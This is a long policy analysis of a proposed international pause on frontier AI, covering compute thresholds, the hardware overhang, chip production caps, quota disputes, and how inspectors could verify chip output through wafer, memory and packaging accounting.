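A limit of 0.6 H100s means nobody could keep even one H100 outside a declared facility. At the low rate, the limit falls below a single chip after two and a half years. The oversight threshold would have to drop from 10²² to 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP after three years. A single H100 can perform that much computation in 11 days at 40% of full speed.

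The catch-up rate is probably the relevant one, since a small hidden project would mostly reproduce what larger developers had already done. That would make the problem worse than the historical threefold figure implies. However, the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues singled out saved less compute at small scale. If future advances follow the same pattern, small clusters would gain less than the table assumes.

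The training cap leaves more room for efficiency gains at first, because its most cautious version starts well below the frontier. The largest runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a hundred times lower. New models at the cap would match the old frontier after two years if training efficiency improved tenfold a year, or after a little over four years if it improved threefold.

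Lowering the thresholds makes enforcement harder. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the search for hidden chips would fail before controls on factories or declared sites. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that compute-based controls would eventually become infeasible if algorithms kept improving, for example once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse. Governments can buy or dismantle surplus chips, but they cannot make researchers forget a published method. If drafters have to postpone restrictions on either chip production or algorithmic research, it is therefore safer to postpone those on production, although research is harder to police.

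### Would the growth continue under a ban?

The example assumes that chip sales and research would carry on more or less as before. Both assumptions are open to dispute.

A ban on large training runs would remove one reason to buy chips. A commenter on a LessWrong post about overhang noted that chips had run short even without a pause, and inferred that manufacturers were already cautious about expanding. The commenter argued that they might invest even less if their largest customers suddenly cut their orders. Some customers use a large share of their computing for development. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

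Other chip buyers would remain, however. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that a lot of capacity lies outside the leading developers, and inference for existing products would continue under the published caps. If half of all chip sales disappeared on the first day and the rest kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would still grow 8.3-fold in three years, about the same as in the low case. Investors who expected the cap to end might also build capacity in advance. A training ban would probably slow the growth of the chip stock, but only a direct limit on production could reliably hold it down.

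The disagreement about algorithms is over how much new methods depend on large experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Its central assumption is that new methods come from experiments that need compute, so in its model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. In one illustrative forecast, slower compute growth means that AI systems first complete month-long tasks at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable because it rules out AI systems that improve their own software without more hardware.

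A training cap reduces experimental compute much less than the slowdown in that model does. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can finish a run of 10²² FLOP in about four minutes, so a developer could do more than 300 such experiments a day without any of them reaching the level at which Scher and colleagues require approval. Barnett's earlier *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that many important innovations needed little compute, and concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

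Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* contrasts the transformer, which brings a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, with smaller changes that bring modest gains at any size. Under a cap, researchers could keep making the smaller changes but would have trouble recognising ideas like the transformer. Progress would probably be slower than the historical rate, but still fast enough that a pause of several years would need restrictions on research.

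### The dispute over the jump

Some people concerned about AI have used the overhang as an argument against slowing down. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains but rejects this argument. The argument is that if the smartest AI systems always need most of the world's chips, no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of such systems, and society has time to adapt. A pause would remove this protection by letting spare chips accumulate. According to the page, racing would still be suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to make such systems safe.

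Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has applied similar reasoning to software. He argued that if AI agents are weak because few people have invested in them, easy improvements are left unmade and accumulate, and progress is abrupt once the investment arrives.

The speed of the jump matters more to this argument than its size. Training compute at the frontier has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so with methods improving threefold a year, effective compute would rise 15-fold a year without a pause, or about 3,400-fold in three years. In the low case with only a training cap, the rise after three years is 216-fold. Even after developers had used up the whole overhang, effective compute would therefore still be lower than it would have been without a pause. This comparison may overstate the benefit, because Epoch AI expects that the leading companies may soon use such a large share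 of the world's chips that their compute can grow only as fast as total chip production. Effective compute after the pause would then be closer to its level without one.

However, the rise would be much steeper. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At 40% of full speed, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under two days. If such a site grew 15.6-fold during the pause, it could complete a 10²⁸ FLOP run in 12 days. Developers would need more time to prepare, but they could use most of the overhang within months. At 15-fold annual growth, by contrast, effective compute rises only about fourfold in half a year, so governments and safety testers have several chances to react before it has risen 200-fold.

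How much of the increase arrives suddenly depends on whether members lower the cap over time. If they leave it fixed, new methods gradually produce better models at the cap, and only the extra chips remain unused until the end. If they keep lowering it to hold capability constant, the gains from new methods are also held back. Lowering the cap gives more protection during the pause and causes a larger jump afterwards.

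*Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that opponents of a pause treat overhang, a second-order effect, as if it outweighed the main effect, which is delay. The post argues that overhang would make a pause harmful overall only if two things were true. Most safety progress would have to come from studying models close to superhuman ability, and the rebound would have to be so fast that researchers ended up knowing less about safety at each level of capability than they would have without the pause. The post disputes the second claim. One reply said that sudden large changes, such as a 32,000-fold increase, are dangerous wherever safety progress comes from.

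Opponents and supporters of a pause debated the issue on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. In the discussion of Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire*, one commenter suggested that progress might return to the old trend only gradually and in part, so that powerful AI would still come later. Another thought a pause was useful only if governments used it to build institutions to control the risks afterwards. Holden Karnofsky's narrower concern, in *We're not ready*, also from 2023, was that a campaign for a full pause might produce a temporary ban on large training runs that left developers free to improve algorithms and post-training and to expand their hardware.

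Historical evidence is limited. In the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one participant examined the total naval tonnage of many countries from 1865 to 2011. The figures seemed to show an overhang for the United States between the world wars, when treaties limited warships, and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. Rearming for an approaching war would produce the same pattern, so the American case is weak evidence about the effect of treaties.

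In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a formal model that favours a pause. He separates the danger of operating a model, which accumulates over time, from the danger of training a stronger one. In his framework, the training danger depends on how far capability advances, not how fast, and early safety research protects against every later model. In his scenario, a developer that first devotes all its computing to safety and then resumes development can reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. These figures come from assumed inputs, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The model also leaves out the main worry about overhang, which is that a rapid climb in capability could be more dangerous than a slow one.

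A steeper rise in capability later is probably acceptable if researchers can make progress on safety during the pause. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they could keep studying models trained before the agreement, some of them well above the cap, but not the next generation. If that isn't enough for progress on safety, the pause does little beyond giving people time to build institutions. In either case, the overhang is a stronger objection to the partial pause that Karnofsky described than to one that also restricts production and research.

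### Lifting the cap in steps

An agreement could avoid the jump by raising the cap gradually. In Gan's model, this could be done without destroying any chips. Suppose a developer spends half its compute on capability research and its total compute quadruples every year. If it starts a year late, it can reproduce the original path with one eighth of its compute, because an eighth of the larger total equals half of the smaller one. It can use the rest to serve customers or support safety research. If its compute instead grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and it started three years late, it would need about 3% of its compute.

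The share would have to be smaller still if researchers had also found better methods during the pause. Inspectors would need to know what the remaining chips were doing. The first increase in the cap would also be hard to choose, because after three years a training run could match one that would have taken 27 times as many FLOP before the pause, or 1,000 times as many. Capability tests on new models, which Al Ramiah and colleagues propose for lowering a cap, would be a better guide to raising one than an assumed rate of progress.

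Lifting the cap in steps also takes longer because chips and methods keep improving in the meantime. Suppose the cap started at the size of the largest runs, and members then lowered it to keep capability constant. After three years, the gap between permitted and available effective compute is 216-fold in the low case. Suppose members then let permitted effective compute rise tenfold every six months. Three steps would be enough if available effective compute stayed fixed, but it grows about 2.4 times in each half-year. Each step therefore narrows the gap only about fourfold, and closing it takes four steps, or two years. At the high rates, available effective compute grows fivefold in each half-year, and closing a 15,600-fold gap takes seven years.

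Members could avoid a jump without closing the gap by letting capability rise at its old pace indefinitely and leaving the surplus unused, but this works only while the agreement holds. If it collapses, every developer can use all of its chips and methods at once, and there is less time to respond than there was when the pause began. Gan calculates, as an illustration, that a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a frozen frontier at the start of a pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. He assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is faster than the chip stock is currently growing.

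Limits on production and research reduce this danger because less capability builds up to be released. In the three-year example with all four measures, available effective compute rises less than sixfold, so a single tenfold step would more than cover the increase.

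## Deciding whether to track, cap or halt chip production

Drafters can treat chip factories in four ways. Members could let firms make as many AI chips as they like, provided inspectors track every one. They could close only the plants that inspectors cannot monitor. They could cap annual production, or they could stop making AI chips altogether.

If an agreement only tracks production, the chip stock keeps growing as before, by a factor of 8 to 16 over three years at the rates used earlier. A full halt shrinks the stock, but slowly at first, because most AI chips are less than a year old. If chips last four years, about 86% of today's capacity would still be running after two years of a halt and 62% after three. The remaining 62% would wear out during the fourth year.

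### What the drafts provide

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues combines tracking with a partial halt and an optional cap. Inspectors would follow every AI chip from fabrication through packaging and assembly to installation in a declared facility. Paragraph 2 requires any plant where they cannot do this to stop making AI chips until the agreement's technical body accepts its arrangements. Paragraph 7 lets the governing council add an annual cap that leaves room for "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications".

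The article restricts manufacturing equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but every sale of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consensus. A factory can supply a country for much longer than the few years that chips last. Scher and colleagues worry about a state that joins, builds up a chip industry with other members' help and then leaves.

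They also considered banning all production of advanced chips, as a fallback if tracking fails or smugglers evade it. A ban would leave no new chips to divert, but members would lose the useful work those chips could have done. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that they made only other kinds of chip. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a halt feasible because so few plants make the advanced parts.

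Al Ramiah and colleagues would make production quotas central to the agreement. Chip-producing states would divide a total among their manufacturers, and a firm would need a licence to produce above a set amount. Governments could raise or lower the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed. Their models include the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which estimates the legitimate need for controlled drugs each year and licenses manufacturers to meet it, and OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. The drug quotas are the better guide, because OPEC's members set their own targets and often exceed them.

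### Breakout time

Overhang matters when an agreement ends as planned. A production cap also affects breakout time if a member abandons the agreement early, because breakout time depends on what that member already owns.

A state that expelled the inspectors could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 19 days on a site the size of Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents running at 40% of full speed. Preparing the code and data could well take longer than the training. A state with chip factories but no spare chips would have to wait several months for fabrication and build a data centre in the meantime. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around 4 months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take 12.

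| What the state has when it leaves | What it must do before training | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in working data centres | Remove the monitoring and reassign the chips | Days to weeks |
| Chip factories, but no spare chips | Make the chips and build a data centre | About 4 to 12 months |
| Neither chips nor a chip supply chain | Rebuild the industry first | A decade or more |

The last figure comes from Scher and colleagues, who say rebuilding "might" take that long if members had decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain. They give no calculation to support this judgement, but it is plausible because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt also find in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people limits how fast manufacturing can grow, and those skills would fade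 if the industry closed.

However, halting AI chip production would not by itself put anyone in the last row. The plants that make AI processors also make smartphone processors and would stay open. A state that left the agreement would mainly have to restore its HBM and packaging lines, which would probably take much less than a decade. To get the longer delay, members would have to dismantle much of the advanced chip industry and scrap existing AI chips. Scher and colleagues chose not to propose this because they expect good verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement to be enough.

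A cap does less than a halt. It cannot lengthen the breakout time of a state that already has a large stock, but it limits how much that state can do before others respond. A site like Colossus 2 could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 60 days. After three years of growth in line with the high estimate, it could perform almost 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 60 days.

Gan models how this growth affects the incentive to comply. In the model, monitoring deters a secret advance only if it is likely enough to uncover the advance while the other country can still respond. If the response time halves, the detection rate has to double. At the start of the pause, a rate of 0.032 a month is enough, which gives a 32% chance of catching the violator in time. After two years of growth in computing, the required rate is 0.067. Neither country would pay for a rate above 0.056, because the monitoring would cost more than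 the agreement is worth to it. In this example, the required rate passes that limit after 18.9 months, and the agreement becomes unsustainable.

A cap that held the chip stock constant would remove the growth that shortens the response time. Gan's dates are only illustrations, because he assumed the monitoring costs and the value each country places on the agreement. His more robust result is that members who let computing grow have to keep improving their monitoring to get the same deterrence.

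Supporters of a pause disagree about whether to accept that growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". Their Plan A lets the chip stock expand. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that computing power under the plan would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, which would let AI systems improve themselves far more quickly if the deal collapsed.

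Plan A calls for destroying the chips made after the deal if the deal fails. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country could hold kill switches for the other's new chips. The countries could also build their data centres in third countries, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a country could then destroy its rival's computing only if it were willing to lose its own. A government may not accept that loss over a small violation. A cap avoids this choice because members never make the chips they would otherwise have to destroy.

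### Choosing the unit

A cap on silicon wafers would be simple to apply at a factory, but like a cap on the number of chips, it would allow more computing power as chip designs improved. Advanced packaging is a narrower bottleneck because the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates it, but a cap on the number of packages would have the same weakness.

H100-equivalents come closest to what members want to limit. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is an earlier version of the draft by Scher and colleagues and defines the unit with a score. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840 with 16-bit numbers and the same with 8-bit numbers, so the score removes most of the ambiguity about number formats.

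The score still leaves out memory, which inference depends on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* shows that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew from about half of AI chip component costs at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, and the newer B300 has 288. A cap of a billion gigabytes would allow 7.1 million H200s or 3.5 million B300s, and the total speed would be similar because a B300 is a little over twice as fast. But a memory cap alone would encourage firms to design chips with less memory per unit of speed, and such chips are still useful for training. The safest choice is a cap in H100-equivalents with a second limit on HBM.

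Drafters also have to specify when a chip counts toward the cap. Epoch AI notes that at the end of the third quarter of 2025, many of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had finished logic dies but no packaging or memory. If the cap counted only finished chips, a firm could stockpile logic dies and complete them quickly after a breakout. The agreement should therefore count each chip toward the quota once, when it passes its final test, and separately limit the stock of unfinished dies.

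### Setting the number

The cap should allow enough production to replace worn-out chips and supply approved uses. This example assumes a starting stock of 40 million H100-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025, projected 100 million by December 2027 with growth of 2.25 times a year, which implies about 44 million in December 2026. If the true stock is different, all the results below change in proportion.

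Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. If chips last four years, replacing a quarter of the stock each year takes 10 million H100-equivalents. Allowing another 5% of the stock for hospitals, scientific research and other approved uses adds 2 million, which brings the cap to 12 million a year.

In the long run, the stock settles at annual production multiplied by a chip's lifespan. The table shows what happens under this cap if the drafters misjudge that lifespan. It assumes that sales grew 2.5-fold each year before the agreement and that every chip stops working at the same age.

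| Actual lifespan | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 40 | 48 | 50 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 years | 40 | 50 | 58 | 61 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 6 years | 40 | 52 | 63 | 74 | 82 | 84 | 72 |

*Stock at the end of each year, in millions of H100-equivalents.*

Even if chips last four years, as assumed, the stock of chips rises by half before it falls. Few of today's chips are old enough to need replacing in the first two years, so most new chips add to the stock. If chips last six years, the stock more than doubles.

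Chip lifespans observed in a booming market probably underestimate how long chips would stay in use under a cap. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do the same job with less electricity, and they would have less reason to do so if new chips were scarce.

A better rule would let a firm make one H100-equivalent of new capacity for each one that inspectors had seen destroyed, in addition to the allowance. The stock would then grow by 2 million a year however long chips last. Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues already contains half of this rule, because it counts broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

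The drawback is that production would swing widely. With a four-year lifespan, owners would need to replace only 1.6 million H100-equivalents in the first year but 24.6 million in the fourth. Manufacturers would either close plants they would need later or keep them idle, and idle plants shorten breakout time. Members could smooth production by scrapping the oldest 10 million H100-equivalents each year, some of them before they wore out. Factories would then make a steady 12 million a year.

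That is still only half of what they made in the year before the agreement, so about half of their capacity would stand idle. Paragraph 7 of Article VI describes excess production capacity as the danger but limits only output. A state with idle plants could double its production within months of leaving the agreement. For the cap to serve its stated purpose, members would also have to remove surplus equipment or convert it to make other products.

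### What a cap would cost

The cap would leave real demand unmet. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. Power for data centres was the usual bottleneck in 2024 and 2025, but chip manufacturing was replacing it.

In the example, factories made 24.6 million H100-equivalents in the past year and would make about 62 million in the next if growth continued. A cap of 12 million would allow less than a fifth of that. The chips prevented by the cap could have run the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples to produce up to 8.6 trillion 1,000-token answers a day, or about a thousand for every person alive. People would not type that many questions, so most of the loss would be in work that AI agents do on their own. Some advocates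 of a pause would count part of this loss as a benefit, because it limits how many AI workers anyone can run.

A training cap would offset some of the loss by freeing chips that developers now use for large training runs. The remaining loss would be uneven, because chipmakers would sell far fewer chips, although at higher prices, while cloud companies would earn more from the chips they already owned. If governments auctioned the quotas, they could collect part of this gain and use it to compensate manufacturers and their workers. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the government paid farmers to grow less.

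Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China alone would set the limit at first, but much of the burden would fall outside those two countries. TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three HBM makers are South Korean. The earlier treaty draft gave the decision to 15 states, ten of them elected. Producing countries would have a better chance of a vote under that arrangement, but it would be harder to agree on a limit.

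### Who keeps the lead

A cap that gave each country a quota in proportion to its present stock would preserve the American advantage in hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI's data, attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to China, or about 5.5%. The share may be larger, because another 3.4 million chips belong to smaller or unknown owners. At 5.5%, China's quota would be 660,000 of 12 million H100-equivalents. Beijing could reasonably object that the cap would make its disadvantage permanent just as its chip industry was growing.

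The US government would object to giving up the chance to increase its lead in AI. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement as a whole would give up the US lead. Some Americans feel strongly about keeping it. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* quotes Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, on the decision to relax export controls: "We are literally handing away our advantage." Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman argue that the right policy depends largely on how soon one expects superintelligence. A government that signed a compute agreement would presumably expect it fairly soon, so it would be especially reluctant to let a rival have more chips.

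One possible trade is to give China the allowance for approved uses. In the example, China's stock would grow from 2.2 million to 10.2 million H100-equivalents in four years, or from 5.5% to 21% of the total. The United States would then have less time to respond. In Gan's model, a country six months behind catches up with a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring a secret advance then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for unless monitoring becomes at least 36% cheaper. A larger Chinese quota should therefore come with closer inspection or data centres on neutral territory.

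Under Article VI, members could normally buy chips from each other, so China would gain access to chips that American export controls now deny it. In exchange, its own plants would have to admit inspectors or stop making AI chips. The United States would keep a veto over sales of chipmaking equipment. The deal would suit China if it mainly wants computing power, but not if it wants an industry that no foreign government can cut off.

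### The naval treaty and the fissile-material talks

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 dealt with a similar dispute over shares. It fixed the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, named the ships to be scrapped, and set when each navy could replace old ones. Japan accepted the smallest share of the three partly because the other two promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific. An AI agreement could similarly compensate countries that accept smaller shares, with concessions on export controls or inspections.

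The treaty held for over a decade, but the comparison with chips is weak in several ways. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that anyone could watch, whereas a factory can make thousands of chips in a few months. Governments saved money by scrapping battleships, but scrapping AI chips destroys a source of income. The navies also competed in cruisers, whose total number was not limited until a further agreement in 1930. A cap on AI chips could similarly push developers towards gaming processors. Japan gave notice in 1934 and was free of the treaty's limits two years later. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, so that members can respond if an outsider begins to catch up. Four months is more than enough time for a large training run, so inspectors would have to stay until the notice expired.

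Efforts to ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons have had less success. The UN General Assembly called for such a treaty in 1993, and the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995. The conference works by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked talks for most of the time since 2009. Pakistan argues that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stockpile, and it wants the treaty to cover existing material too. China could make the same argument against a production cap that ignored existing chips.

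Plutonium remains usable in weapons for generations, so a country that stops making it with a smaller stockpile stays behind. But chips last only a few years, and members could change each country's share when replacing them. A compute agreement also needs far fewer founders than the 65 states whose consent the Geneva conference requires. However, the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all stopped making fissile material for weapons by the late 1990s without a treaty, largely because they had more than they needed. No leading AI company thinks it has enough chips, so a similar voluntary halt in chip production is unlikely.

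## Verifying how many chips are made

Inspectors need a reliable count of new AI chips whether an agreement caps production or only tracks it. A chip's main parts come from a few specialised factories, usually owned by different companies in different countries. Inspectors can check the count by comparing the records each company keeps.

### Who makes the parts

ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. It also accounts for 90% of shipments of immersion machines, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026). TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity to make logic chips with 5-nanometre-generation or newer processes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats that share as uncertain and uses a range of 85% to 95%.

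Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants run the TSMC process used to make most of these chips.

Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Micron's HBM revenue reached nearly $2 billion in its quarter to August 2025. That is a little over a fifth of the world market, based on Epoch AI's estimates of its size, which leaves almost four-fifths to the two Korean firms.

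TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging method, was 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and analysts expected it to reach 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. Packaging is becoming less of a bottleneck. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) reports that orders are spilling over to the packaging firms SPIL and Amkor and to Intel. Inspectors would therefore have to cover those companies' plants too.

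Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. A memory or packaging plant is therefore a better place to count AI chips than a logic plant, where most wafers are used for other products.

### Following a chip to the data centre

| Step | Main firms | What inspectors can count |
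|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Machines, their locations and the wafers they expose |
| Logic wafers | TSMC | Blank wafers delivered, wafers started and finished |
| Wafer test | TSMC and testing firms | Working dies and rejects |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Tested stacks shipped |
| Packaging | TSMC, with some work at SPIL, Amkor and Intel | Packages started, finished and failed |
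| Final test | Packaging and testing firms | Finished chips, by serial number |
| Shipment | Server makers | Serial numbers sent and received |
| Installation | Data-centre owners | Serial numbers in the racks |

Lithography machines are the easiest items to track. An EUV machine costs $150 million to $400 million and has over 100,000 parts. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML engineers, so an agreement could require those engineers to report where each machine is and how much it has run. But counting machines gives only a loose upper limit on AI chip output, because the same machine can print phone chips or AI chips.

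At the wafer stage, inspectors can monitor production through the photomasks, the patterned plates from which a lithography machine copies a design. Every design needs its own set, so inspectors could keep the masks for AI chips under seal and record each use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests having inspectors check that plants make only authorised designs, and proposes controls on the supply of blank wafers.

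Each finished chip gets a serial number, which server makers and data-centre owners can report when the chip changes hands. Serial numbers are easy to copy, so a secret cryptographic key inside the chip is a better identifier. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well the chip protects it. If a government extracted the key, it could pass off a second chip as the first.

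### An accounting example

Suppose the cap is 12 million H100-equivalents a year, as in the earlier example, and firms use all of it to make chips of one design. Each chip has two 800-square-millimetre logic dies and eight memory stacks, and counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

A wafer is 300 millimetres across, and the outer 3 millimetres are unusable. The rest has the area of 85 dies, but the round edge cuts through many of them, so about 60 whole ones fit. The yield is the share of dies that work, and Epoch AI puts it at 50% to 85% for advanced processes. The example assumes a yield of 70% and a 5% loss in packaging:

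240,000 wafers × 60 = 14.4 million dies

14.4 million × 0.70 = 10.08 million working dies

10.08 million ÷ 2 = 5.04 million packages started

5.04 million × 0.95 = 4.79 million finished chips

4.79 million × 2.5 = 12 million H100-equivalents

Each wafer therefore provides about 20 chips, or 50 H100-equivalents. Now suppose the manufacturer reports the number of wafers honestly but understates the yield and keeps the extra dies:

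| Declared yield (true yield 70%) | Hidden dies | Hidden chips | H100-equivalents hidden in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 144,000 | 68,400 | 171,000 |
| 68% | 288,000 | 136,800 | 342,000 |
| 65% | 720,000 | 342,000 | 855,000 |
| 60% | 1.44 million | 684,000 | 1.71 million |

An error of one percentage point would hide 171,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of full speed, these chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four hours. An error of five points would hide more than 660,000 H100-equivalents, the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) for all chips smuggled to China up to the end of 2025.

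Yields can easily move by five points as engineers improve a process, so the declared figure alone would not raise suspicion. But the hidden dies are useless without memory and packaging. If the manufacturer declares 65%, it can account for only 4.68 million packages, while the memory makers have delivered stacks for 5.04 million:

Stacks received: 40.32 million

Stacks in declared finished chips: 35.57 million

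Stacks in declared packaging failures: 1.87 million

Stacks missing: 2.88 million

A gap of 7% is hard to overlook, because memory makers test each stack and invoice the customer for it. If inspectors can balance the memory accounts to within 0.5%, a manufacturer could hide at most about 200,000 stacks, enough for 24,000 finished chips, or 60,000 H100-equivalents. The memory check therefore cuts the number of H100-equivalents that a five-point error could hide from 855,000 to 60,000.

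The packaging plant might try to explain the missing stacks by reporting more failures. It would have to claim a loss of almost 12%, but Epoch AI puts losses at 1% to 5% for the most mature version of CoWoS. Inspectors could also ask to see the failed packages, and the plant would be unable to produce 342,000 of them.

Inspectors can also demand scrap at the logic plant. If the manufacturer has to hand over every rejected die, inspectors can subtract the rejects from the total instead of trusting the declared yield. In the example, the manufacturer would have to hand over 5.04 million rejects but would have only 4.32 million. It could make up the difference with fakes, but if inspectors examined 20 rejects chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake.

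Annual totals for wafers and chip sales can differ widely without any cheating. A logic wafer is finished about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and ten weeks of production at the capped rate is 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors would therefore need to follow individual batches and count the stock at the start and end of each period. Sales figures are a particularly poor guide to production because many finished chips can remain unsold. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites.

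Even with good production accounting, the 60,000 H100-equivalents that could go undetected each year would be a problem for an agreement with a low training cap, because they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 hours. Inspectors could reduce the risk by adding up discrepancies over several years, since honest errors tend to cancel out and theft always leaves a shortage. Production accounting gives much better protection under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same chips would need 16 months to reach in a single run.

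### Shared plants and commercial secrets

The example assumes that inspectors know which wafers are for AI chips. TSMC shipped about 3.4 million wafers on its 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes in 2025. If it labelled 1% of those wafers as phone chips when they held AI chips, it would hide 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

The two kinds of wafer look different. A phone processor is about 100 square millimetres, so a wafer holds several hundred small rectangles instead of 60 large ones. Scher and colleagues add that current AI chips are recognisable by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Gaming processors are harder to distinguish by size because the biggest are nearly as large as AI chips. Designers can also split a processor into many small dies, in which case inspectors would need to compare each mask set with an approved design.

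The memory check would catch mislabelled wafers too, if the chips use HBM. A manufacturer could evade this check by using ordinary memory, as gaming cards do. Such chips would be slower at many AI tasks but still useful, so the agreement should count any large processor with matrix circuits, whatever type of memory it uses.

Companies guard their yields closely because customers could use them to estimate a manufacturer's costs, and rivals could use them to judge its technical progress. Anyone who counts both the wafers and the working dies can calculate the yield, so a plant cannot prove its output without revealing its yield to the inspectors, and the agreement can only control who else learns it.

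*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing data that protect privacy. For example, a plant could give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's test records. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but if the records were later changed, they would no longer match it. Inspectors could then examine the records from a few randomly chosen days, and member governments would see only the total number of chips.

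Public information cannot replace this access. Epoch AI used TSMC's revenue to estimate how many 3-nanometre wafers the company shipped in 2025. Its estimate is about 93,000 wafers higher than another analysis firm's. If all 93,000 wafers held the AI chip in the example, they would amount to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of the cap.

Packaging estimates are no more reliable. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DigiTimes report that Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026. The capacity figures above imply a total of roughly one million wafers, so Nvidia's share would be about 80%, compared with an estimated 59% in 2025. Nvidia's share may have grown that much, but it is at least as likely that one of the estimates is wrong.

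### Lessons from missile and nuclear inspections

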